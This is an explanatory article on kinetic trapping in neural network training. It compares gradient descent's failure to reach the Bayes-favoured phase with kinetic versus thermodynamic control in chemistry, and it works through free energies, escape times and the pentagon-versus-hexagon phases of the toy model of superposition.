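# Kinetic trapping and thermodynamic preference: when gradient training misses the phase the Bayesian posterior favours

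## Posterior preference, training dynamics and what it means to miss a phase

In neural networks, kinetic trapping occurs when training stays in one kind of solution, although the data and prior assumptions favour another, because moving to the favoured one would take longer than the time available. The term comes from chemistry, where a reaction can yield the product that forms fastest instead of the most stable one. Studying kinetic trapping involves asking which solution the data favour and whether training can reach it before the run ends, and answering one question helps little with the other.

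A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss measures how badly the network fits the data with a given set of weights. Training usually means some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which takes a small random batch of examples, works out in which direction the loss on that batch falls fastest, moves the weights a short way in that direction, and repeats with a new batch. The learning rate controls the length of the step. Because every batch is a random sample, the steps are noisy, and smaller batches make them noisier.

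SGD ends with a single set of weights. Bayesian statistics instead assigns a probability to every possible set. It starts from a prior φ(w), a distribution over weights w chosen before any data arrive, and after n examples it gives the posterior:

p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n · Lₙ(w))

Here Lₙ(w) is the average loss on the n examples. The loss must be a negative log-likelihood, which covers the two most common choices, squared error and cross-entropy. Nobody computes this distribution for a large network. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) describes true Bayesian inference as infeasible in practice and local search such as SGD as a substitute for it. *From Global to Local* (2025) notes that even approximate samplers have no theoretical guarantee of covering a network's whole posterior. The posterior still matters because singular learning theory, developed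 by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, makes exact predictions about it. Those predictions apply to trained networks only to the extent that training ends where the posterior mass is.

### Phases and their free energy

Weight space is too big to discuss point by point, so theorists divide it into phases. A phase is a region whose networks share a structure, usually organised around one critical point of the loss (a point where the slope is zero) or a connected set of them. For example, two units of a network might duplicate each other in one phase and compute different functions in another.

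The local free energy of a phase is minus the logarithm of its posterior weight before normalisation:

F = −log ∫ φ(w) · exp(−n · Lₙ(w)) dw, with the integral taken over the phase

The lower a phase's free energy, the higher its posterior mass, so the Bayes-favoured phase is the one with the lowest free energy. Free energy is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. A difference of one nat between two phases gives odds of about 2.7 to one in favour of the lower, and a difference of ten nats gives odds of about 22,000 to one. The phase with the lowest free energy therefore dominates the total and the others contribute exponentially little, as *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) notes.

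A phase can have a large mass because its loss is low or because a large volume of its weights has low loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how the volume of weights near the phase's best point with loss within ε of that point's loss changes as ε shrinks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapts a result of Watanabe's: the volume shrinks like ε to the power λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. In two of its examples, each with two weights, the loss w₁² + w₂², a round bowl, has λ = 1, and the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which is zero along both axes, has λ = 1/4. Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 therefore shrinks the low-loss area by a factor of 10,000 for the bowl but only tenfold for the other loss.

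A bowl-shaped minimum in d dimensions has λ = d/2, so for well-behaved statistical models the LLC is half the number of parameters. In a neural network, many changes to the weights leave the function unchanged, so λ can be much lower. Lau and colleagues also interpret λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify the region when an already small tolerance is halved.

The link from volume to free energy takes one rough step. With n examples, weights whose loss exceeds the best in the phase by much more than 1/n receive exponentially little posterior weight. Nearly all the mass therefore comes from weights within about 1/n of the best, and their volume goes as (1/n) to the power λ. Multiply by exp(−nL), where L is the loss at the best point, and take minus the logarithm:

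F ≈ nL + λ log n + c

The rigorous proof needs algebraic geometry, but the result has this form. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) uses this result to compare phases within one network. Its constant c includes the phase's share of the prior and terms that grow no faster than log log n.

The term nL grows in proportion to the number of examples n, while λ log n grows much more slowly. The posterior can therefore favour a crude phase with a low λ when there are few examples, despite its poor fit, but the fit dominates as examples accumulate. A Bayesian phase transition is the point at which two phases swap places in the ranking.

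### A worked example

Let phase A have L = 0.10 and λ = 2, and let phase B have L = 0.08 and λ = 5. B fits better but has a smaller volume of low-loss parameters. If the constants are equal, the free energy of A minus that of B is 0.02n − 3 log n.

| Examples n | F of A | F of B | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 62.4 | 71.1 | about 5,700 to 1 for A |
| 1,043 | 118.2 | 118.2 | even |
| 2,000 | 215.2 | 198.0 | about 30 million to 1 for B |
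| 4,000 | 416.6 | 361.5 | about 10²⁴ to 1 for B |

The preference crosses near n = 1,043. By n = 2,000 B leads by about 17 nats.

The favoured phase is therefore defined only for a given n, and it also depends on the prior and the data. Suppose the prior density around B is a thousandth of the density around A. That adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to B's free energy and moves the crossing from 1,043 to about 1,436 examples. At n = 1,200, the original prior and this one favour different phases on the same data. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) makes the general point that changing the prior can delay or remove a Bayesian transition. The crossing also depends on the data distribution, through both L and λ, and random variation between training sets will shift it somewhat.

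Using the formula this way is also awkward, because it describes the limit of large n, while a crossing happens at a specific n that may be modest. Chen and colleagues concede that theory alone may not settle whether the formula is good enough at a given sample size, so they checked theirs against posterior samples.

### How long it takes to get from A to B

With 2,000 examples, the posterior odds favour phase B over phase A by 30 million to one. If SGD starts in phase A, how long does it take to reach B?

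The standard tool is the Kramers–Arrhenius law, which physicists and chemists use for the rate of thermally driven escape. Berglund (2011), in *Kramers' law*, reviews its derivations. Picture a particle that slides downhill on a landscape while random kicks of constant strength, the temperature T, jostle it. Starting from the bottom of one valley, its mean time to reach another is roughly

time ≈ C · exp(barrier / T)

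The barrier is the height of the lowest pass out of the starting valley, measured from that valley's floor. The factor C depends on the curvature at the floor and at the pass. (In its textbook form C also assumes a floor that curves upwards in every direction. A degenerate phase, with its flat directions, violates this, so only the exponential part is a safe guide here.)

If the easiest route from A to B climbs from a loss of 0.10 to 0.11, the barrier is 0.01. At a temperature of 0.001, the exponential factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000. At half that temperature, it is e²⁰, about 5 × 10⁸. Whether training has time to cross from A to B in either case depends on C and on the length of the run.

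This calculation does not use the odds of 30 million to one. If B's loss fell from 0.08 to 0.05, its lead at n = 2,000 would grow by another 60 nats, but the wait in A would stay the same because the height of the pass above A would not change. B's depth affects the wait to return from B to A. Berglund's process is reversible, so the ratio of the waiting times out and back is tied to the ratio of the masses of the two phases at that temperature. A strong preference for B means that a particle that has reached B will stay there a long time, but it does not guarantee that the particle will get there.

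A phase is metastable if it holds the system for a long time but is not the favoured one. When the noise is weak, escape times from such a phase are close to exponentially distributed, so a run that has been there a long time is no closer to escaping than one that has just entered. If training lasts a tenth of the mean escape time, about one run in ten escapes, and runs that differ only in random seed will end in different phases.

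In *On micromodes in Bayesian posterior distributions and their implications for MCMC*, Agrawal, Grazzi and Roberts (2026) found that, even in a simple statistical model, a sampler can spend a long time in a region with very little posterior mass. When the data contain very distant outliers, each of the most extreme ones can create its own small peak in the posterior. The mass of such a peak is exponentially small in the sample size n, but the peak is wide and grows wider with more data, and the time their sampler needs to escape it grows as a power of n.

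Chen and colleagues write that there is "no necessary relation" between transitions of the posterior and transitions during training. A Bayesian transition might have no counterpart in SGD because the phases are far apart or separated by high energy barriers. They do conjecture a link in the other direction, called the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It says that if training jumps from one phase to another, the posterior also has a transition between the same two phases at some sample size. Because the hypothesis covers only transitions that occur in training, a phase that training misses is not a counterexample.

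### Why a sampler can slow down as the answer gets clearer

Sampling from the posterior directly can run into the same problem, because many samplers are versions of the jostled particle. In the long run, that particle visits each point with probability proportional to exp(−V/T), where V is the height of the landscape. This matches the posterior when V is the loss and T is 1/n, apart from a small correction for a smooth prior. The exponent in the waiting time is then n times the rise in loss.

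For the barrier of 0.01, the factor is about 22,000 at n = 1,000, where the posterior is still split almost evenly between A and B. It rises to about 5 × 10⁸ at n = 2,000 and 2 × 10¹⁷ at n = 4,000. As n grows, the posterior comes to favour B overwhelmingly, but B also becomes harder to reach from A.

The temperature of SGD depends on training settings and not directly on n, so SGD need not cool as data accumulate. But if SGD noise really acted as heat, a run at a temperature of 0.001 would have the same balance between phases as the posterior at n = 1,000, which favours A by about two to one. The run could cross from A to B with a wait of a factor of 22,000, but it would not tend to stay in B, even with 2,000 examples. At a temperature of 0.0005, the balance would favour B, but the wait would rise to a factor of 5 × 10⁸.

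### SGD noise is not true heat

Gradient training is usually assigned an effective temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, put this temperature into the Kramers–Arrhenius law and compare the result with escape times in small linear networks. Doubling the batch size or halving the learning rate halves the temperature, which should square the exponential factor in the escape time.

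For small steps, the translation would be exact if the noise were equally strong everywhere and in every direction. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe how SGD departs from this condition. Its noise is strongest in the directions where the loss has the most curvature, varies across weight space, and may include occasional very large jumps, although researchers dispute the evidence for those. Even after the loss has settled, the weights can keep circulating, which doesn't happen in thermal equilibrium. The simple ratio also leaves out momentum and breaks down for large batches.

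How much does this change the waiting time? Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, worked it out for squared-error loss. Under their approximations the strength of the noise is proportional to the loss itself, so a network that fits well receives weak kicks. The escape time then follows

time ∝ (loss at the pass / loss at the floor)^(b/(ηh) + 1 − k/2)

where b is the batch size, η the learning rate, h the curvature at the floor along the escape route, and k the number of directions with appreciable curvature. The ratio of the losses has replaced their difference. Suppose the exponent is 20. A climb from 0.10 to 0.11 contributes a factor of about 7. A climb from 0.01 to 0.02, with the same rise of 0.01, contributes about a million. Phases that already fit well hold SGD much more firmly than the thermal law would predict.

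The learning rate appears in the exponent of this result, so Huang and Deng's summary of it as a power-law dependence on the learning rate is misleading. At a fixed loss ratio, the logarithm of the escape time is still linear in batch size divided by learning rate, as in the thermal law. Observing this linear relationship in an experiment that varies only those two settings therefore confirms activated escape of some kind, but doesn't show that the noise behaves like thermal noise.

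The same analysis complicates comparisons with the posterior. In the approximation of Mori and colleagues, SGD noise vanishes along flat directions. A degenerate phase owes much of its posterior mass to those directions, and a thermal particle would wander along them, but SGD in this approximation does not. SGD does leave phases with many sharply curved directions more readily, which also favours simpler solutions. However, this is a different mechanism, and there is no reason to expect it to trade off fit against volume as the posterior does.

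### Barriers of loss, barriers of volume and runs that are too short

An energy barrier is a rise in loss that every route out of a phase must climb. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) treats it as the basic way a poor local minimum traps SGD. If the rise is large compared with the noise, escape can take an extremely long time. If a path leads to lower loss without ever climbing, this failure cannot occur, though other kinds of failure still can.

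An entropic barrier delays escape without any rise in loss, because few paths lead out. In *On free energy barriers in Gaussian priors*, Bandeira, Maillard and colleagues (2022) constructed regression problems in which the number of parameters grows in proportion to the number of data points, N. The average likelihood has a single peak and rises steadily towards the true parameters, and almost all the posterior mass lies in a small ball around them. They proved that a sampler that moves in small steps can still need a time exponential in N to enter that ball from a bad starting point further out. This happens because volume shrinks so quickly towards the centre. In 100 dimensions, a ball of half the radius holds about 10⁻³⁰ of the volume of the full ball, so random steps lead outwards far more often than inwards, and the pull of the likelihood is too weak to compensate. Bandeira and colleagues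 compare the sampler to supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point.

Their theorem covers samplers with limited step sizes, a worst-case start and a regression function built for the purpose, so it is not a theorem about SGD. The samplers' noise creates the obstacle. Without noise, gradient descent on that average likelihood would go straight to the favoured phase, since the slope points towards it throughout.

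Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, looked for a related effect in image classifiers. Their toy model has two variables and the loss ½g(y)x². The loss is zero everywhere along the line x = 0, so nothing obstructs movement in y. But noise keeps x slightly away from zero, and where g(y) is large, even a small displacement raises the loss substantially. Averaging over x leaves an effective landscape (T/2) log g(y), where T is the noise temperature, and this pushes y towards places where the valley is wide. (Their equation omits the factor of one half, which doesn't affect the argument.) If the curvature g is four times higher in the middle of the path than at its ends, the particle is half as likely to be in the middle as at either end. If the curvature rises fourfold in a hundred such directions at once,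 the middle is less likely by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰. The temperature cancels out of these ratios, so lowering it slows the particle's movement but doesn't make the barrier exponentially harder to cross, as it would with an energy barrier.

Di Carlo and colleagues trained residual networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled images, and joined pairs of trained networks by low-loss paths with no loss barrier between the ends. Curvature, however, rose sharply in the interior of the paths. When they started networks partway along a path and confined SGD to it, the networks drifted back to the nearer end, faster with smaller batches and with larger learning rates. Near the end of the path, some even drifted towards higher loss. This is good evidence that curvature and noise can confine training where the loss alone would not. But confining SGD to the path is artificial, since ordinary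 SGD leaves it, and the experiment does not show that the posterior favours one end over the other.

Sometimes there is no barrier of either sort and the run is too short. A phase can sit around a saddle or a long, nearly level stretch, where the way out is downhill but very slow. On a stretch of length 1 with a slope of 0.0001, each step at a learning rate of 0.01 covers a millionth of the distance, so a run of 100,000 steps stops a tenth of the way across. The loss is flat, so this may look just like a network stuck behind a barrier, but doubling the learning rate here only halves the wait. With an energy barrier of 0.01 and an effective temperature of 0.0005, the same change would, by the thermal law, shorten the wait by a factor of about 22,000.

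## Kinetic and thermodynamic control in chemistry, and Ostwald's rule

When hydrogen bromide reacts with butadiene, the less stable product forms faster. Butadiene is a chain of four carbon atoms with a double bond at each end. Hydrogen attaches to an end carbon, leaving a positive ion whose charge is shared between carbons 2 and 4. Bromide can then attach at carbon 2, giving the 1,2 product, or at carbon 4, giving the 1,4 product.

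At 0 °C the reaction gives 71% of the 1,2 product and 29% of the 1,4 product, according to OpenStax's textbook chapter *Kinetic versus Thermodynamic Control of Reactions*. At 40 °C it gives 15% and 85%. If a chemist warms the cold mixture to 40 °C with hydrogen bromide present, the ratio slowly changes to 15:85.

The 1,2 product has the lower barrier, so it forms faster. The 1,4 product is more stable because its double bond sits inside the chain. At 0 °C almost no molecules of either product have the energy to break up, so their proportions in the mixture depend on how fast each formed (kinetic control). At 40 °C both products can revert to the ion and react again, and the more stable 1,4 product accumulates (thermodynamic control).

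### Barriers set the early ratio and stability sets the late one

Let B be the barrier from the ion to a product and G the free energy of the product itself. If the two reactions differ only in their barriers, then

early ratio of 1,2 to 1,4 = exp((B₁,₄ − B₁,₂) / RT)

late ratio of 1,4 to 1,2 = exp((G₁,₂ − G₁,₄) / RT)

where T is the absolute temperature and R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per mole per kelvin. At 298 K, RT is 2.48 kJ/mol, so a difference of 5 kJ/mol gives a ratio of e^2.02, or about 7.5. If the difference lies in the barriers, the early mixture favours the faster product by 7.5 to 1. If it lies in the stabilities, the late mixture favours the more stable product by 7.5 to 1.

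Solving the formulas for the energy differences, using the butadiene figures, gives a barrier difference of about 2.0 kJ/mol and a stability difference of about 4.5 kJ/mol. If the stability difference is the same at 0 °C, the equilibrium mixture there would contain 88% of the 1,4 product, slightly more than at 40 °C. The cold reaction therefore yields mostly 1,2 product even though equilibrium favours the 1,4 product by about seven to one. Heating slightly weakens this preference but allows the mixture to reach equilibrium.

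How long the early ratio lasts depends on the barrier from the 1,2 product back to the ion, and neither formula gives this time. If the barrier were 100 kJ/mol, warming from 0 to 40 °C would make the 1,2 product return to the ion about 280 times faster. Neither formula applies between the early and late regimes. For example, Master Organic Chemistry's *Reactions of Dienes* gives a ratio of 45:55 at room temperature.

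The usual explanation for why the 1,2 product forms faster is that carbon 2 carries more of the positive charge. *Addition of hydrogen bromide to 1,3-butadiene* (2018) describes a 1979 experiment that casts doubt on this. Nordlander and colleagues added deuterium chloride to a related molecule whose ion has nearly equal charge at the two sites, and the 1,2 product still made up about 75% of the result. They proposed that the chloride is closer to carbon 2 when the ion forms. The same account cautions that in many reactions the faster product is also the more stable one, so a conflict between speed and stability needs evidence in each case.

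### Ostwald's rule of stages

Many substances can crystallise in more than one form, called polymorphs. In 1897 the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald proposed that a less stable form usually appears first and more stable ones replace it later.

The standard explanation is nucleation. A crystal has to start as a tiny cluster, and a cluster gains free energy from its volume but pays for its surface. For a sphere of radius r, with a gain g per unit volume and a cost γ per unit area, the free energy of the cluster is

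ΔG = 4πr²γ − (4/3)πr³g

The free energy of forming a cluster of radius r rises until r = 2γ/g and then falls. Clusters smaller than this tend to dissolve, and larger ones tend to grow. The height of the peak, 16πγ³/(3g²), is the barrier to nucleation.

The nucleation barrier is proportional to the cube of the surface energy and inversely proportional to the square of the free-energy gain. Suppose the stable form has a barrier of 60 in units of the thermal energy. A form with 20% less gain and 20% less surface energy has a barrier of 48, and its nuclei appear about e¹², or 160,000, times as often. If its surface energy were only 10% lower than the stable form's, its barrier would be about 68 and the stable form would appear first. The rule therefore depends on the less stable form having a low enough surface energy. The usual reason to expect this, given by Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026)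 in *Ostwald's Rule of Stages in one-dimension*, is that less stable forms tend to resemble the liquid or solution they grow from. Meister (2021) cites measurements by Söhnel that support the pattern, with exceptions.

Which form crystallises also depends on concentration. In a dilute enough solution, crystallising the less stable form would not lower the free energy, so only the stable form can appear. Hadjittofis, Vargas and Litster (2022), in *Exploring the role of crystal habit in the Ostwald rule of stages*, report that at very high supersaturation, calcium carbonate passes through two less stable forms, vaterite and aragonite, before it reaches calcite.

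Chen, Xia and colleagues observed Ostwald's rule in a system without a nucleation barrier of this kind. They put a short peptide on graphite, where it assembles in rows. Lengthening a row doesn't enlarge its ends, so there is no growing surface energy to overcome. At 4 micromolar, the less stable arrangement still appeared within 6 minutes, while the stable one took about 31 minutes to appear in the region they monitored. The less stable rows then dissolved as the stable ones grew. At 1 micromolar, only the stable arrangement formed. They infer that the first pair of molecules in a stable row has a higher barrier to assembly, perhaps because the molecules must stretch further and displace more water.

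### Benzamide and ritonavir

Benzamide was the first molecular compound in which chemists found two crystal forms. According to *Suppression of Disorder in Benzamide and Thiobenzamide Crystals by Fluorine Substitution*, Liebig and Wöhler slowly cooled a hot solution of it in 1832 and obtained needles, which later turned into the stable form. However, *Polymorphic Solid Solutions in Molecular Crystals* reports that the less stable forms are elusive and often crystallise alongside the stable one.

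The HIV drug ritonavir shows how long a less stable form can last. *Disappearing Polymorphs Revisited* (Bučar, Lancaster and Bernstein, 2015) describes how Abbott Laboratories launched the drug in 1996 in capsules based on Form I, the only crystal form then known. In 1998 a less soluble form, Form II, precipitated in the capsules, which then failed their dissolution tests. Laboratories exposed to Form II could no longer make Form I. One part per million of Form II was enough to seed more of it, because a seed is already past the critical size, so growth doesn't have to wait for nucleation. Abbott had to withdraw the capsules temporarily and lost an estimated $250 million or more in revenue.

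Form II was more stable than Form I all along. Two years of producing Form I had shown only that it was easy to reach, and Form I's higher calculated density wrongly suggested that it was the stable form. Similarly, if every training run ends in one phase, that is poor evidence that the posterior favours that phase.

Chemists eventually recovered Form I under controlled conditions, so "disappearing" is an overstatement. Sacchi, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Crystal size, shape, and conformational changes drive both the disappearance and reappearance*, also recovered it by grinding the drug in a ball mill. Milling reverses the order of stability, so Form I reappeared because it had become the thermodynamically preferred form, rather than because the drug had escaped a kinetic trap.

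### A tendency with exceptions

Ostwald wrote loosely of the "nearest" state and, as Meister (2025) notes, did not use the word "metastable". Frenkel (2008) gives the common reading, that the first phase to form is the one closest in free energy to the starting phase. Meister prefers to read "nearest" as having the smallest energy barrier, which would make the rule a version of the Arrhenius law. Meister's reading is easier to defend, but under it the rule no longer predicts anything from stability alone.

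Hedges and Whitelam (2011), in *Limit of validity of Ostwald's rule of stages*, found that both readings can fail. They simulated particles on a grid that attract their neighbours, more strongly when aligned. Over part of the range they studied, stability increases from vapour to disordered liquid to crystal. With weak alignment forces, the easiest route from vapour to crystal passes through the liquid. With stronger forces, the order of stability is the same, but the direct route has the lower barrier, by about five units of thermal energy. Particles that rotated quickly then crystallised directly, contrary to the free-energy reading, while those that rotated slowly formed the liquid despite the higher barrier, because they could not align in time.

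### From the beaker to the training run

The chemical terms have rough counterparts in training:

| Chemistry | Training |
|---|---|
| Product | The phase in which the run ends |
| Stability | Low local free energy for the given data, prior and n |
| Temperature | Effective temperature, roughly learning rate divided by batch size |
| Reaction time | Number of steps, scaled by the learning rate |
| Barrier | Rise in loss on the easiest way out, or the rarity of ways out |
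| Seed crystal | Starting weights that already lie in the favoured phase |

Several researchers have proposed parts of this mapping. Ersoy and Wiesner put the effective temperature into the chemists' rate law, and Bandeira and colleagues compared a stuck sampler to supercooled water. Hennick goes further and compares the formation of features in a network to precipitation, in which dissolved substances react to form a solid.

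Precipitation starts with small clusters, which grow and then rearrange into a more orderly solid. In Hennick's account, training likewise starts with many weak detectors of patterns in the data. Those that reduce the loss most receive the strongest gradients and weaken the others as they grow, and regularisation later removes those left over. Hennick also compares learning-rate warmup, which starts training with small steps, to keeping a solution cool until its first nuclei are stable. As evidence, Hennick cites LLC curves from a small language model that rise slowly, then quickly, and finally fall.

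Hennick acknowledges that the argument is not fully rigorous, and there is little evidence for it. Many processes start slowly, speed up and end with a cleanup stage, including descent from a plateau with no barrier. Nucleation theory more specifically predicts a critical size. An experimenter could test for one by shrinking a young feature by different amounts and resuming training. If the feature disappears when shrunk below some size but recovers when left above it, the result would support the comparison with nucleation. If it always grows back, there was no barrier to its growth. Hennick's nuclei are also structures inside one network, whereas a phase describes the whole network.

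The table also leaves out a difference in numbers. A beaker holds an enormous number of molecules, so one experiment gives a ratio of products. A training run ends in a single phase, so the counterpart of a 71:29 ratio is 71 out of 100 runs with different random seeds ending in one phase and 29 in the other. A seed crystal can convert the material around it, but starting one network in the favoured phase has no effect on other runs. It only tests whether training stays in that phase.

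### Where the mapping breaks down

A chemical system at equilibrium obeys detailed balance, meaning each reaction runs forwards as often as it runs backwards. As with Berglund's jostled particle, this relates how long a molecule stays in one form to how stable that form is. If products A and B turn directly into each other, and each molecule of A converts at a tenth of the rate of each molecule of B, then A is the more stable product at that temperature.

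SGD need not obey detailed balance. Suppose it leaves phase A for phase B once in 10,000 steps on average, and B for A once in 1,000. It will spend ten times as long in A as in B, but the posterior could still favour B by 30 million to one. Warming the butadiene mixture and waiting is a good test of which product is more stable, but training a network for longer, or with more noise, tests only where SGD tends to settle. The free energies have to be estimated separately.

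In chemistry, temperature controls both how fast molecules cross barriers and how strongly the final mixture favours the stable product. In training, SGD noise controls how fast the network crosses barriers, while n sets how strongly the posterior favours one phase.

Ostwald's rule also describes a different sequence from the one the posterior favours as n grows. Ostwald's sequence unfolds over time under fixed conditions, and the first form is less stable from the start. In the Bayesian sequence, the added data change which phase is most stable. Benzamide has a counterpart to the Bayesian sequence. Kras, Carletta and colleagues (2021), in *Switching polymorph stabilities with impurities provides a thermodynamic route*, showed that small amounts of another compound, nicotinamide, make the elusive form III more stable than form I, so form III crystallises because the conditions favour it.

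The two sequences can disagree, as in the earlier example where the posterior switches from phase A to phase B near 1,043 examples. If Ostwald's rule carried over to training, a run with n fixed at 2,000, where the posterior favours B, would pass through A and then reach B, matching the Bayesian order. A run with n fixed at 500, where the posterior favours A, would pass through B and then settle in A, the reverse of the Bayesian order.

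The order in which solutions appear during training is therefore not enough to identify the process that produced it. Networks that learn modular addition can memorise their examples long before they find a general solution, while in some regression tasks a general solution appears first and is later replaced. To call either an Ostwald sequence, a researcher would have to show that the earlier phase already had the higher free energy at the n in question. This is harder when every step uses fresh examples, because training time and the amount of data then grow together.

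## The toy model of superposition: a pentagon where the posterior prefers a hexagon

Comparing the phase the posterior favours with the one training reaches is easier when the network is small enough for a theorist to list its phases and calculate the loss and LLC of each. Chen and colleagues studied a network with 18 weights. It has to copy six numbers from input to output through a middle layer that holds only two. Interpretability researchers call it superposition when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as this one does.

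The network computes

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W has two rows and six columns, b is a list of six biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is an arrow in the plane that stands for one feature. In every example exactly one feature is active, each with equal probability, and its value is uniform between 0 and 1. The loss L is the expected squared error of the copy.

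When feature i has the value x, output j receives x times the dot product of arrows i and j, plus the bias of output j. Ideally this would be x for the feature's own output and zero or less for the others. Arrows at least 90 degrees apart don't interfere, but only four fit in a plane. With five or six arrows, neighbours interfere. Negative biases suppress some of the interference, but they also suppress small inputs.

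In the best regular hexagon, each arrow has length 1.32 and each bias is −0.62. A feature at full strength produces 1.13 at its own output and 0.25 at each neighbour's, and a feature value below 0.35 produces no output. The best pentagon has length 1.17 and bias −0.28. It copies its five features more accurately but does not represent the sixth. Its average squared error is 0.016 when one of the five is active and 0.333 when the sixth is. The hexagon's average squared error is 0.048 for every feature, so its overall loss is lower.

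### Why polygons are critical points

Rotating all the arrows together leaves the loss unchanged, and so does relabelling the features. If you turn a regular hexagon by 60 degrees and relabel its corners, you get the same network, so the gradient must affect all six corners alike. Reflection symmetry means the gradient has no sideways component on any arrow. The gradient can therefore only change the common length or the common bias, and setting both slopes to zero gives two equations in two unknowns. Chen and colleagues found solutions for polygons with five to eight corners when the number of features equals the number of corners. They found none for nine to 203 features, leaving aside multiples of four.

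In the six-feature network, the pentagon's sixth arrow has zero length and its sixth bias is negative, so the sixth output is zero on every example. Small changes to that arrow and bias therefore do not affect the loss. The other five arrows form the best pentagon for five features, so the whole configuration is a critical point.

These free directions explain the LLCs. For phases as regular as these, λ is half the number of directions in which the loss curves upwards. The hexagon's only free direction is rotation, which leaves 17 of its 18 directions and gives λ = 8.5. In the pentagon, the unused arrow (two numbers) and its bias (one) can also vary freely, which leaves 14 and gives λ = 7.

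A variant called the 5⁺-gon has the same five corners but a positive sixth bias of exactly 1/12. The sixth output is then always this small constant instead of zero, which lowers the loss slightly. This fixes the bias and holds the sixth arrow at zero, so λ returns to 8.5.

| Phase | λ | L | ½‖w‖² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 7 | 0.06874 | 3.62 |
| 5⁺-gon | 8.5 | 0.06180 | 3.63 |
| 6-gon | 8.5 | 0.04819 | 6.38 |

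### Where the preference crosses

The hexagon's loss is lower by 0.02055 and its λ is higher by 1.5. If the constants are equal, the two free energies cross where

0.02055 n = 1.5 log n

which gives n ≈ 445. But Chen and colleagues report about 600, and their definitions allow two other answers as well. They define the likelihood as proportional to exp(−½ × squared error), which would make the negative log-likelihood half of L. With that factor of one half, the crossing moves to about 1,010.

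The paper's figure uses L as printed, without the half, and adds a constant for the prior. A standard normal prior has density proportional to exp(−½‖w‖²), so longer arrows and larger biases raise the free energy. The constant is 2.75 nats larger for the hexagon than for the pentagon. Solving 0.02055 n = 1.5 log n + 2.75 gives n = 601.

| | L as printed | L halved |
|---|---|---|
| No constants | 445 | 1,010 |
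| Prior term included | 601 | 1,317 |

The prediction of 601 is much less precise than it looks, because near n = 600 each extra nat in the constants moves the crossing by about 55 examples. The prior term is only one of those constants. It leaves out the curvature of the loss at each polygon, for instance, and it treats the pentagon's free directions crudely. The unused arrow is free only while it stays short and its bias stays negative, and the prior puts only a few per cent of its mass there. That alone should favour the hexagon by roughly three nats.

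### Sampling the posterior

Chen and colleagues checked the prediction with the No-U-Turn sampler (NUTS), which uses gradients to make long moves through weight space. They drew 10 data sets for each n and ran six chains on each data set from random starting points. Each chain ran for 5,000 iterations after a warm-up of 500, and they kept every tenth sample. They labelled each of the 3,000 samples per data set by the number of polygon corners and positive biases, then inspected clusters of samples to make sure the labels matched the shapes.

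The most common phase changed from pentagon to hexagon between n = 600 and n = 700. Below about n = 400, the samples were too spread out to classify reliably. Sampling a five-feature version also confirmed the prediction that a 4-gon with one positive bias never dominates, although its loss is lower than that of the plain 4-gon.

The agreement with 601 doesn't settle whether the half belongs in the calculation. According to the paper, the sampler used the likelihood as defined, with the half. If so, the neglected constants must favour the hexagon by about six nats to bring the crossing down from 1,317. The speed at which the hexagon takes over gives some evidence. If the two phases are equally likely at n = 650, the formula gives odds for the hexagon at n = 1,000 of about 700 to 1 with L as printed and 19 to 1 with L halved. In the sampling run shown for n = 1,000, the hexagon dominated,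 but pentagons still formed a visible cluster and every chain visited the less common phases. That looks closer to 19 to 1, though a single data set is weak evidence.

Either way, the sampled posterior switches to the hexagon, which holds most of the posterior mass at n = 1,000. This is stronger evidence of a preference for the hexagon than the formula alone.

At n = 4,000 the sampler got stuck. Most chains started in the 5⁺-gon, and only one of them reached the hexagon. The share of hexagons among the samples depended mainly on how many chains had started there. According to the formula, the hexagon has more posterior mass than the 5⁺-gon from n ≈ 200, or n ≈ 400 with the half, so the stuck chains stayed in a phase with almost no posterior mass. A sampler is expected to slow down like this when its barriers grow in proportion to n.

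### What SGD did

Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples with a batch size of 20 and a learning rate of 0.005. They started 30 runs from a 4-gon with a little random noise and trained for 4,500 epochs, or 225,000 steps. They chose this start so that runs would pass through high-loss critical points early, which makes transitions easier to see. In a separate experiment, they started 400 runs from posterior samples drawn at n = 100 and trained for 5,000 epochs.

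In both experiments, the loss settled on plateaus whose heights matched the losses calculated for the polygons. Only about a quarter of the 30 runs changed phase after reaching a first plateau. These transitions followed four chains. Below, a plus marks an unused feature with a positive bias, and a minus marks a corner whose bias is so negative that its output never fires.

- 4⁺⁺⁻ → 4⁺ → 5 → 5⁺
- 4⁺⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁺⁻ → 4
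- 4⁺⁻⁻⁻ → 4⁻⁻
- a 4-gon with two pluses and several minuses → 4⁺⁻⁻ → 4⁻

At each step the loss fell and the estimated LLC rose. The estimates are rough. A true LLC cannot be negative, but at its standard settings the estimator gave negative values for the most degenerate 4-gons because its sampling moved into a phase with lower loss. With settings tuned to each phase, the estimator gave 7.7 for the pentagon and 9.0 for the hexagon, against exact values of 7 and 8.5.

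The transition from pentagon to hexagon is missing from the list. Chen and colleagues had not observed it in training, but they say it may happen with a low probability per step.

### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

These results led to the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: "The dynamical transitions α → β encountered in neural network training have Bayesian antecedents." A dynamical transition occurs when a training run moves from the neighbourhood of one critical point to that of another without encountering a third. It has a Bayesian antecedent if β becomes more probable than α under the posterior at some sample size, even if another phase is more probable than both.

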